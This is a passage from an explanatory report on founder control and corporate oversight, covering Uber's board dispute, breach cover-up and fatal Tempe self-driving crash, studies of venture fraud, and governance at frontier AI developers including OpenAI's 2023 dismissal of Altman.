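Kalanick could now fill three board seats as he liked and held a fourth as chief executive. He also held about 35% of the Class B stock, which gave him a large say in who filled four more. He would keep control of the three new seats even if the board dismissed him.

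Benchmark signed this agreement, and its partner Bill Gurley, then an Uber director, approved it. By Benchmark's own account, the change giving the founder the new seats would have failed without its votes, so it could have blocked the change.

Benchmark alleged that Kalanick had tricked it by hiding misconduct. Its most specific example concerned Otto, a new self-driving vehicle startup. In April 2016 Kalanick presented Uber's directors with a plan to buy Otto for an estimated $680 million. Otto's founder, Anthony Levandowski, had just left Google's self-driving car division, later called Waymo, which accused him of taking 14,000 confidential files. Uber had hired a forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg, to check whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept Google's property. Benchmark claimed that Kalanick knew the firm's interim findings before the vote on the board seats but did not tell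 Benchmark or the directors.

Benchmark had a reason to say it had been deceived. Even if its account is right, before spending $680 million on a rival's former employees, the directors might have asked what checks Uber had made on them. Uber settled with Waymo in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

Kalanick's position weakened quickly in 2017, as Fowler's post, Waymo's lawsuit and the Greyball story appeared within weeks of one another. On June 20, nine days after the board adopted the Covington recommendations, five large investors including Benchmark demanded his resignation in a letter, the *New York Times* reported. He resigned that day. Benchmark said he promised to fill two of his three board seats with independent directors, whom almost all the other directors would have to approve. In return, it said, it refrained from suing him for fraud and from joining other investors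 in a public campaign to remove him.

He then appointed himself to the third seat. According to Benchmark, he also refused to sign the agreement that would have made his promises about the other two seats binding. Benchmark asked the court to cancel all three seats, arguing that he wanted to fill the board with allies and return as chief executive. Kalanick's lawyers answered that the dispute belonged in arbitration and that Benchmark was trying to "silence and sideline" a man who had made the firm billions.

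The judge put the case on hold and sent the dispute to arbitration, and no court decided who was right. In September Kalanick filled the two empty seats without consulting the board. In October the directors agreed on a package that removed the extra votes attached to some shares and added independent directors. Benchmark dropped the suit in January 2018, when the Japanese company SoftBank completed a large investment in Uber that the package depended on.

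Investors could force Kalanick out because, unlike Holmes at Theranos, he had never held a majority of the votes. Benchmark also had billions of dollars at stake, whereas FTX's outside investors each held only a small share of the company. But Uber's investors acted only after four months of public scandal, when Kalanick was endangering the value of their shares. Their behavior in 2016, when most of Uber's troubles were still secret, is consistent with the view that VC firms compete to please founders.

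### The data breach that Uber concealed

In the fall of 2016, hackers stole data about 57 million people from Uber, a figure reported in The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Neither the public nor regulators knew about the theft when Kalanick resigned. The fullest account of the cover-up is Judge McKeown's (2025) appeal ruling in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*. Sullivan, who was appealing his conviction, was the security chief who had announced the end of Greyball's use against regulators.

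Uber had suffered the same kind of breach in 2014, when a hacker found a login key in code that somebody had posted publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers store their work. The key opened Uber's data store, which held information on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to investigate Uber's data security. Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, in 2015, and he testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

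In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found more keys and downloaded unencrypted data, including the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and his staff paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's "bug bounty" program, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. In exchange, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted.

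Kalanick knew at least part of what had happened, because Sullivan told him that the hackers had signed the "contract". Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel about the breach, but he told other employees that he had, so anyone on his team who was uneasy had reason to believe that the company's top lawyer already knew. Sullivan was also a deputy general counsel and was helping to run Uber's response to the FTC. He was therefore responsible both for finding security failures and for defending the company's security record, and reporting the breach would have contradicted his own testimony.

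The cover-up lasted throughout the Covington inquiry and ended because Uber changed its chief executive. Dara Khosrowshahi, an outsider, took over in the fall of 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC, which had already agreed to a settlement with Uber, withdrew it and imposed stricter reporting duties.

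A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, he argued that the agreement with the hackers had authorized their access, so there was no felony to conceal. Judge McKeown and two colleagues held that permission granted afterward could not make the break-in legal. He also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything, but the judges held it was enough that Uber had such a duty and that he had caused the company to break it. They upheld the conviction in March 2025 and declined to reconsider in November. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for June 29 shows that it refused to hear the case.

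Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. The trial established what Sullivan hid from the FTC, but the jury did not have to decide how much Kalanick understood or why no procedure alerted the board to the theft of millions of people's data.

### The crash in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was testing hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

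The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the most detailed public account of how any part of Uber managed risk. Companies have less reason to withhold information from the NTSB because it does not assign legal blame and the law bars anyone suing for damages over a crash from using any part of its report. The agency also works alongside companies, and its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists an Uber safety manager as a member of the group that gathered facts about Uber. Much of the evidence, however, came from recordings made before anyone knew there would be an investigation.

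Uber's software first classified each object it detected, then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual behavior of such objects. If the software changed the classification, it discarded the past positions and started again. This happened repeatedly as Herzberg walked across the road.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
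|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | a vehicle | no path toward the car |
| 5.2 | an unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | a vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | a vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | a bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | a bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | an unknown object, partly in the car's lane | nowhere, so the car planned to steer around her |
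| 1.2 | a bicycle | into the car's path |

The sensors detected her from about 350 feet away, early enough for the car to stop, but the software never recognized that she was walking steadily across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its human operators to watch for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

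When the software finally detected the danger, it was programmed to wait one second before it could brake. Uber's engineers had included this delay because the system often raised false alarms, and braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't sound an alert until the second had passed. Even then, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, the car sounded the alert and slowed gently.

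The speeds that the NTSB lists imply that the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the one-second delay began. It needed about 68 feet to stop with the hardest braking that police measured on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her even if it had braked that hard immediately, but at a much lower speed. However, Uber's software capped braking below that level and limited how quickly it could build up.

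The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons: the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between the systems if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research center also got good results when it re-created the crash with a dummy. Uber's engineers solved both problems within nine months of the crash by changing their radars' frequency and working with Volvo on which system had priority.

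### One operator and no safety division

With these safeguards missing, safety depended entirely on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

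It also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes, and these explain why her distraction was so dangerous. Until the fall of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person and had the driver take notes on a simpler tablet. The company told investigators that the change let it put more cars on the road, so this is an unusually clear case of growth pressure. A second person might have seen Herzberg and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

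People are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail, and they get worse as the machines improve. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but rarely checked the recordings, and then usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and probably missed others. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

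Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who was in charge of keeping the cars running, also had to assess those risks and decide when testing was too dangerous.

Robbie Miller, a manager who worked on test operations, objected anyway. Five days before the crash, he emailed the unit's head, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers. He called the software dangerous and the operators poorly trained, according to The Information, which published the email in December 2018. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quoted him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass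 of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he also asked the company to put the second person back in each car.

His figure seems high compared with the 37 other crashes and incidents the NTSB counted over about 18 months, and in most of those another driver hit the Uber car. But the agency counted only cars that were driving themselves, while Miller may have included damage that happened under human control. Five days also gave his superiors little time to respond. His email proves that someone inside the unit had recognized the danger and its simplest remedy, but his superiors may not have been ignoring the problem for long.

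Arizona did not check on the tests either. It required no application from companies that tested cars with a person inside, and federal safety reports were voluntary. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

### Why the reforms did not reach the self-driving unit

Herzberg died nine months after Uber's board adopted the Covington recommendations. Uber removed the second operator from its self-driving test cars during those months, after Kalanick had resigned. His resignation therefore did not make the self-driving unit more careful.

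The narrow remit explains much of this. None of the recommendations mentioned car testing. They included a board committee that might meet the executives responsible for risk, and the direct line from compliance staff to the audit committee. But the self-driving unit had no safety department to use that line. A compliance officer reviewing harassment policies at headquarters would have had no particular reason to ask how many people sat in a test car in Arizona. Miller sent his warning to the people who ran the program and their lawyers, and nothing in the public record shows that it reached a director before the crash.

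Uber was also distracted in the summer of 2017, when it had no permanent chief executive while its largest investor and its founder fought over the board. The pressure to catch up with Waymo continued after Kalanick left. He had called self-driving cars "existential" for Uber, because a rival that needed no drivers could charge much less for a ride.

Keeping a second operator in each test car required only a willingness to test fewer cars, and Uber had been paying for one until a few months before the crash. A risk officer with the authority to object could have forced somebody senior to defend removing that operator. The board can more fairly be defended for not reforming the systems and culture of a company of more than 12,000 people in nine months. The self-driving unit itself later expected to need four to five years to build a full safety management system.

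It is not known whether Uber's directors discussed the choice. The NTSB studied the self-driving unit, not the board, and no trial has examined what the directors knew about the tests.

### What changed afterward

In its *Statement on Covington & Burling Recommendations* (June 2017), Uber promised that the reforms would "ensure the mistakes of the past will not be repeated". The evidence is stronger for some of the later changes than for others.

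The changes to the board are the easiest to verify. Kalanick lost his extra votes, the board gained more independent directors, and in 2018 it appointed an independent chair, Ronald Sugar. Uber went public in May 2019 and became subject to the disclosure and audit rules for listed companies. Kalanick left the board that December. These changes made it easier for directors to overrule a chief executive, but they aren't evidence that directors have used this power well.

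The self-driving unit stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and removed the one-second delay. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The unit hired a head of safety from outside, moved safety and training staff out of the operations department, and let any employee request a halt to testing.

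Uber ran the circumstances of the crash through its newer software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This simulation shows that the engineers had fixed the faults that killed Herzberg, but it can't reveal faults that nobody has found. The NTSB concluded in 2019 only that the new safety system and closer supervision of operators began to address the problems. Uber agreed to sell the unit to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020, well before it expected to finish the safety system, so nobody can judge how well the completed version would have worked at Uber.

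The workplace reforms have had fewer outside checks. In December 2019 Uber agreed to pay $4.4 million to settle an investigation by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had found reason to believe that the company tolerated sexual harassment and retaliation. The settlement covered conduct as far back as 2014, so it is weak evidence of whether conditions had improved by then. Uber also accepted three years of outside monitoring, a stronger commitment than a company statement.

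The best test of the changes came in September 2022, when another hacker broke into Uber's internal systems. The company confirmed the attack publicly within hours and said it was in contact with law enforcement, whereas it had taken about a year to disclose the 2016 breach. The new managers probably deserve some of the credit, but the two cases are not fully comparable. The 2022 hacker had announced himself to Uber's employees and to reporters, which made the attack nearly impossible to hide, and Sullivan was on trial that month for hiding the earlier one.

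## What statistical studies of startups show

Few people could overrule the founders of Theranos, FTX and Uber, but these three cases are not enough to show that founder control causes disasters. People study them because they went wrong, which leaves out founder-controlled companies that did well, such as Airbnb.

To see why the missing companies matter, suppose that 10 of 1,000 startups end in scandal and that founders control 8 of those 10.

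| | Founders control 800 of the 1,000 startups | Founders control 400 of the 1,000 startups |
|---|---|---|
| Scandals at founder-controlled startups | 8 of 800, or 1% | 8 of 400, or 2% |
| Scandals at other startups | 2 of 200, or 1% | 2 of 600, or 0.3% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 startups, ten have scandals, and founders control eight of those ten. If founders control 800 of the 1,000 startups, scandals are equally common with and without founder control. If founders control only 400, scandals are six times as common at the startups they control as at the rest. Someone who looks only at the ten scandals can't tell which is true. Founder control is so common among the largest startups that a scandal at almost any of them would look like a story about a powerful founder.

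Studying failures alone is still a good way to learn how misconduct develops. *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (Weiss and Radoynovska, 2026) analyzed court data on ventures and founders that faced fraud prosecutions between 2000 and 2023. Founders' deceptions grew more elaborate as the gap widened between the growth outsiders expected and the company's real performance. This matches what happened at Theranos. But because every venture in the sample faced prosecution, the study leaves out the many founders who miss their targets and admit it, so it can't show how often such a gap leads to fraud.

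### How *Venture Fraud* identified its cases

To find out whether founder control goes with more misconduct, researchers need to compare companies that got into trouble with companies that didn't. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for venture-backed American startups founded in 2000 or later. It identifies fraud cases involving 614 of them, including Theranos and FTX.

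| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| Civil cases brought by the SEC | 124 |
| Criminal cases brought by the Justice Department | 77 |
| Other lawsuits that judges did not dismiss | 200 |
| Shareholder class actions about the period soon after a stock market listing | 204 |
| Lawsuits that judges dismissed or plaintiffs withdrew | 85 |
| Allegations or investigations found only in the news | 17 |

The rows add up to more than 614 because some companies appear in several of them.

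"Fraud" in this study means alleged fraud. One of the strongest cases is against Charlie Javice, who told JPMorgan that her student finance startup, Frank, had about 4.25 million users when it had closer to 300,000. A judge sentenced her to more than seven years in prison. In one of the weakest cases, investors accused Spartan Micro's chief executive of hiding financial distress, and a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration without deciding whether the accusation was true. Dyck and colleagues include unproven allegations because judges often dismiss suits on procedural grounds and because the expense of suing discourages baseless claims.

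The study leaves out bribery, labor violations, personal misconduct and anything else that did not lead to an allegation of fraud. Harm to customers therefore counts only if somebody also alleged deception. The ride-hailing company Lyft is in the sample because investors alleged that it had misled them about how often sexual assaults occurred on its rides. The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe would not count. Most of the cases involve lying to investors, who were victims in 89% of the SEC cases, while the general public was a victim in 6.5%, so the results may be a poor guide to companies whose main danger is an unsafe product.

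A revised version by Dyck and colleagues covers 654 startups and reaches the same main conclusions. The detailed figures below come from the February 2026 version.

### Which startups faced fraud allegations

Dyck and colleagues followed 78,852 startups year by year, from their founding until a fraud began or the company closed, was sold or went public. They asked which features of a company in a given year predicted that a fraud would start that year. They used the start of a fraud rather than its discovery because discovery depends partly on who is looking. Frauds began at 519 of the companies. In an average year, a fraud began at 0.067% of the startups.

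The study counts a board as founder-controlled if founders and other executives hold more than half the seats, or exactly half while investors hold fewer. It compares companies in the same industry and year, and adjusts for age, valuation, money raised and board size. After these adjustments, the yearly chance of a fraud beginning was 0.059 percentage points higher at companies with founder-controlled boards. Dividing this by the average yearly chance of 0.067% gives the study's best-known result, that companies with these boards are 88% more likely to commit fraud.

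| Difference between startups | Difference in the yearly chance of fraud, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| Founders control the board | 88% higher |
| Investors own 10 percentage points more of the company | 22% lower |
| The company has one more investor | 8.4% higher |
| The share of investors that aren't independent VC firms is 10 points higher | 8.4% higher |
| The share of funding with an enlarged priority claim is 10 points higher | 15% higher |

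An enlarged priority claim entitles investors to more than their original money back before founders receive anything. In the risk-seeking model of venture capital, such terms encourage founders to gamble, which fits the result in the last row. The results on the number and type of investors fit the argument that shareholders with small stakes rely on one another to do the monitoring.

Dyck and colleagues also found that, compared with companies where founders controlled the board, the yearly chance of fraud was 0.115 percentage points lower where investors controlled it, but only 0.033 points lower where investors and executives had equal numbers of seats. This suggests that leaving the deciding vote to an independent director helps less than giving investors a majority, although companies that accept investor control may differ in other ways.

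Governance was a better predictor of fraud than the founders' backgrounds. Five measures of governance explained about 0.016% of the variation in whether a fraud began, 5.6 times as much as five founder traits, which explained about 0.003%. Such low figures are normal because rare events are hard to predict, but they mean that an investor could not use either set of measures to pick out the fraudulent companies.

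The traits were the founder's age and gender, and whether the founder worked alone, had started companies before or had attended a top university. Founders who worked alone were 18% more likely to commit fraud, and the other traits mattered little. These data support the claim that a founder's résumé reveals little about the risk of fraud. The researchers made a broader claim in a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, writing that "The problem is not mainly who founders are," but none of the five traits measures honesty.

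### From relative to absolute risk

The importance of an 88% increase depends on how common fraud is to begin with. If 0.5% of startups without founder control commit fraud, an 88% increase would put the rate for founder-controlled startups at 0.94%. Among 1,000 startups of each kind, about 9 founder-controlled ones would commit fraud, compared with 5 of the others.

Dyck and colleagues found that 1.85% of startups that had raised at least $10 million had been involved in a detected fraud at some point, well above the illustrative 0.5%. Larger companies may commit more fraud, but their fraud may also be detected more often because they are more visible and have more money worth suing for. The 1.85% covers a company's whole life and all types of board, so multiplying it by 1.88 would not give the rate for founder-controlled companies.

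Among these better-funded startups, founder control raised the yearly chance of fraud by 0.071 percentage points, which is about 52% of the average yearly chance of 0.137%. If the founders kept control for ten years, the extra risk would add up to about 0.7 percentage points, or seven more frauds per 1,000 companies.

Nobody knows how many frauds go undetected. If one in three were detected, the true rate among startups that raised at least $10 million would be about 5.6%. Even if few startups commit fraud, the total losses can be large. The sentencing judge found that FTX's customers alone lost about $8 billion.

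The study measures one harm of founder control, fraud, but does not try to measure its benefits. If founder control raised the share of startups that become huge successes from 6% to 7%, a VC firm would gladly accept seven more frauds per 1,000 companies in exchange for ten more big winners. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that terms favorable to founders may be best for investors for this reason. They add that the resulting level of fraud may still be too high for society, because patients and customers bear some of the harm.

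### Newly listed companies and dual-class shares

Fraud is more likely to be discovered at some private companies than at others, so Dyck and colleagues ran a separate test on companies that had just gone public. These companies all face the same disclosure rules, and many lawyers look for reasons to sue them. A suit about the first two years after listing may also reveal problems that began while the company was private.

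The test covered 4,094 stock market listings. Among companies that had raised VC money, 8.6% faced a class action about those two years that judges did not dismiss, compared with 3.4% of the others. This is partly because VC firms choose different kinds of companies. After adjusting for industry, year, size and growth, which was possible for only 1,707 companies, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, or 54% of the average.

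Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to 2013–2023, when founders had more power than before. But the adjusted gap was about as large in 2002–2012 (4.5 percentage points) as in the later period (4.3). The earlier sample was less than half the size, so chance could more easily explain its result. This test is good evidence that companies with VC funding face more suits, but it gives little reason to think the problem is new.

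Among companies that had raised VC money, those whose founders controlled the board before the listing were 42% more likely to be sued. Those that listed with dual-class shares, in which one class has extra votes, were 80% more likely to be sued, an increase of about 6.6 percentage points relative to the group's average rate of 8.3%.

In a 2023 article for Columbia Law School's blog, Ofer Eldar defended dual-class listings as a solution to governance failures at large private companies. A founder who can retain control after going public has less reason to keep the company private and exempt from the disclosure and audit rules for listed companies. Almost 30% of American listings in 2017–2019 were dual-class, and most of these companies were founder-controlled technology firms.

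The higher rate of lawsuits doesn't refute Eldar's argument, because Dyck and colleagues compared dual-class companies with other listed companies. A determined founder's alternative may be to stay private, where shareholders know less and find it harder to sue. Theranos never had to publish audited accounts, and Holmes controlled nearly all the votes anyway. Investors would have been better protected if Holmes had held ordinary shares, but even a dual-class listing might have protected them better than no listing.

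### Lawsuits as a measure of fraud

The study's main weakness is that governance can affect who sues as well as who commits fraud. Investors who discover that a founder has inflated revenue can dismiss the founder quietly if they control the board, but may have to go to court if they don't. Companies with more investors also have more potential plaintiffs.

Dyck and colleagues argue that regulators can't see a startup's internal contracts, so those contracts should not affect which companies regulators pursue. This is reasonable for the SEC and the Justice Department, but it doesn't apply to suits by investors, who know what their contracts say. The test on newly listed companies reduces this problem because any public shareholder can sue. Founder control still predicted more suits there, but the relationship was smaller and statistically weaker.

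The size of the effect also depends on which cases are counted. Without dismissed suits and unproven allegations, founder control is associated with an increase of about 70%, and without cryptocurrency companies the increase is about 75%. Without class actions it falls to about 47%, and the evidence for it becomes weak. The class-action data are flawed, however, because they rarely show when the misconduct began. The researchers assumed that it began in the year of the listing.

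The growth of venture fraud over time is uncertain for similar reasons. Among startups that had raised at least $10 million, the share with a detected fraud rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Over roughly the same years, fraud rates fell among companies owned by private equity funds and were flat or falling among public companies. This suggests that stricter regulators did not cause the rise, but investors may have become more willing to sue. VC firms used to avoid suing founders because there was little money to recover and a suit would hurt their reputations, according to *The End of Faking It in Silicon Valley*. Dyck told its reporter that having more money at stake changes that calculation.

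VC firms also face lawsuits. *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (Epstein, 2026) describes a study by the law professors Abe Cable and Emily Strauss, who found that about a quarter of active VC firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. The share of these suits alleging a breach of duty to a company or its shareholders grew to nearly 40% by the end of the period. Cable and Strauss think plaintiffs pursue VC firms largely because a failed startup has no money left, while its investors still do. A VC firm may invest in dozens of companies, so one suit in twelve years is weak evidence about its conduct. Their explanation is also a reason to be careful with *Venture Fraud*, because plaintiffs tend to sue where there is money to recover, whether or not the underlying misconduct is worse.

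### Why some founders have control and others don't

Founders win control when investors are eager to fund them. Eager investors may also expect faster growth, which creates a separate temptation to lie. Because founder control is not randomly assigned, researchers who compare companies can mistake the effect of those expectations for the effect of control.

Dyck and colleagues tried to address this by comparing each company with itself at different times. Suppose a startup's founder controls the board for four years and investors control it for the next three. If frauds tend to begin while founders have control, the founder's character can't explain the pattern, because the founder is the same person throughout. The increase in this comparison was 0.078 percentage points a year, somewhat larger than before. This is the study's best evidence that control itself matters. But the comparison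 can't rule out causes that change along with control, such as a surge of interest in the company that gives the founder more bargaining power and raises expectations in the same year.

*Venture Fraud* also lacks data on who controlled the board in 72% of the company-years it covers, and adjusts for the gaps statistically. Commercial databases can be seriously wrong about board control even when they list a board's members. When Ewens and Malenko (2020) added government filings and their own research on directors to one such database for *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, the finding on who controlled the board changed in 49% of cases. *Venture Fraud* builds on their data, which should reduce this kind of error.

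Ewens and Malenko followed 7,780 startups from 2002 to 2017. After the first funding round, founders and executives most often controlled the board. After the second, neither side had a majority on 36% of boards, which gave independent directors the deciding vote. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards. The share of boards that investors controlled after the second round fell from 60% at startups that first raised money in 2003 to about 25% at those that first raised money in 2013. Founder control almost doubled over the same period.

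In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power, so many startups no longer had to buy expensive servers and needed less money from investors. Investor control of boards then fell in the most affected industries relative to others. Ewens and Malenko conclude that founders keep more control when they have more bargaining power. This explanation is more benign than neglect by investors, because a founder who needs less outside money can reasonably give up less control, and early control may encourage founders to work harder.

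Independent directors also protect founders from investors. Companies were 19% more likely to have an independent director with a deciding vote if one of their first investors had a record of replacing chief executives. They were less likely to have one if the investor had backed the founder before. Founders and investors each seem to want a neutral director when they have reason to fear the other.

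Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), found that replacing founders improved startups' performance. Startups that replaced a founder did worse on average than those that didn't, but this comparison is misleading because investors mostly replace founders when a company is already in trouble. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict executives from joining rival companies. These changes made it easier or harder to hire a new chief executive for reasons unrelated to how well a particular startup was doing.

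The reversal is strong evidence that VC firms can add value by dismissing founders, at least where the supply of outside managers affects the decision. It does not show that firms should dismiss founders more often in general, and it concerns business performance rather than misconduct. A founder who fears dismissal may also have more reason to fake good results. *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement* (Laux, 2026) examines these issues together.

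### Hot funding markets

Investors compete hardest for startups when money is plentiful. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) describes how this competition weakens due diligence. To keep its reputation among founders, a VC firm hurries its own review and relies on those that other investors have supposedly done. If every investor does this, nobody examines the company properly.

Dyck and colleagues measured how "hot" the market was in each industry and year by comparing startups' valuations with the money they had raised. Startups that raised their first VC money in a market one standard deviation hotter than average were 27% more likely to be involved in fraud later, a rise from about 0.9% to 1.15%. The statistical evidence for this increase is fairly weak. StrictlyVC, a venture industry newsletter, reported a figure of 19% from the revised study.

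Fraud may be more common in hot markets because they attract dishonest founders, or because they reflect excitement about an industry where fraud is easy. To separate these explanations from the effect of plentiful money, the researchers looked at how much had recently flowed into buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Pension funds and other large investors tend to put money into buyouts and venture capital at the same time, so venture money can become plentiful for reasons unrelated to the startups. This method gave a 139% increase in fraud, but it may partly measure general optimism, which could both raise buyout funding and make founders more willing to exaggerate. Fraud was higher in hot markets in all three estimates (19%, 27% and 139%), but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

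### What happens after an accusation

Dyck and colleagues did not find that founders accused of fraud go on to start fewer VC-backed companies. If accusations did end careers, founders would have a reason to be honest even with a weak board. The study matched each accused founder with a similar founder who had never been accused, and counted the new VC-backed startups each founded over the next six years. The accused founders started 0.017 more on average, which is not statistically significant, and the estimate is precise enough to make a large decrease unlikely.

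The researchers conclude that the venture market does not punish fraudulent founders. But they count proven and unproven accusations alike, and investors may have looked into some and correctly decided that they were baseless. Few of the founders went to prison. A founder whose company settled a class action after a disappointing listing is in a very different position from Holmes or Bankman-Fried.

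VC firms do seem to suffer after backing a scam startup. Lyu and Shen found that these firms made fewer new investments afterward than firms that had not backed one, mainly because they pulled back from the scam's industry. They also screened and monitored startups more carefully, and they raised less money from the institutions that fund them. This gives VC firms a financial reason to check on founders, although the penalty comes only after somebody exposes the scam.

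## Who can overrule the leaders of AI developers

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Meta and SpaceX, which has owned the developer xAI since February 2026, each have a founder who alone has enough votes to replace the board. Elizabeth Holmes had the same power at Theranos. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a separate body with a public mission helps choose the company's directors, an arrangement that Theranos, FTX and Uber never had.

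| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who else can stop a release | Known uses of these powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The company's board | The foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within five days. The safety committee has formally requested two delays. |
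| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stockholders | The company's board | The company's board | The trust has appointed directors. Nobody is publicly known to have overruled Dario Amodei. |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding most votes | In practice, nobody without Musk's consent | In practice, nobody without Musk's consent | None known |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding about 61% of votes | In practice, nobody without Zuckerberg's consent | In practice, nobody without Zuckerberg's consent | None known |
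| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's shareholders, with two founders together holding just over half the votes | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's board | None known |

### Founders who hold the votes

Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. Most of the votes he doesn't control have favored the change, but his votes have defeated it. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

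Larry Page and Sergey Brin also have shares with ten votes each at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Each has about a quarter of the votes, so neither can win a vote alone, but together they could replace the board, which could dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Neither founder has run the company since 2019. Google DeepMind is a division of Google and has no independent board. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, and that Google had refused.

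Musk now controls xAI through SpaceX. A filing with the federal communications regulator before the two companies merged showed that he held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so its directors no longer answer to Delaware's judges for failures of oversight. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported that SpaceX was due to list its shares in June 2026, but a listing doesn't reduce a founder's votes.

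A company's legal commitment to a public purpose offers little protection if the person it is supposed to restrain can remove it. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to CNBC, xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it.

Meta and Alphabet are still much easier to scrutinize than Theranos was, because they are listed companies. That scrutiny makes it hard to invent revenue, but it does much less to stop a founder from releasing a dangerous model, especially one that investors expect to be profitable.

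### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation made it a nonprofit without stock, so it had no shareholders to elect directors. The directors chose one another, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. Microsoft later committed about $13 billion but got no board seat. Altman had no special voting rights and owned no shares in the company, so under these rules he was much easier to remove than Holmes, Bankman-Fried or Kalanick.

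By November 2023, departures had reduced the board to six people. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned that day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

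More detailed reasons came out later. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Both had a reason to justify a decision that had gone badly, and much of Sutskever's material came from one other executive, Mira Murati. But in both accounts the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them, and a part-time board relies heavily on the chief executive for information.

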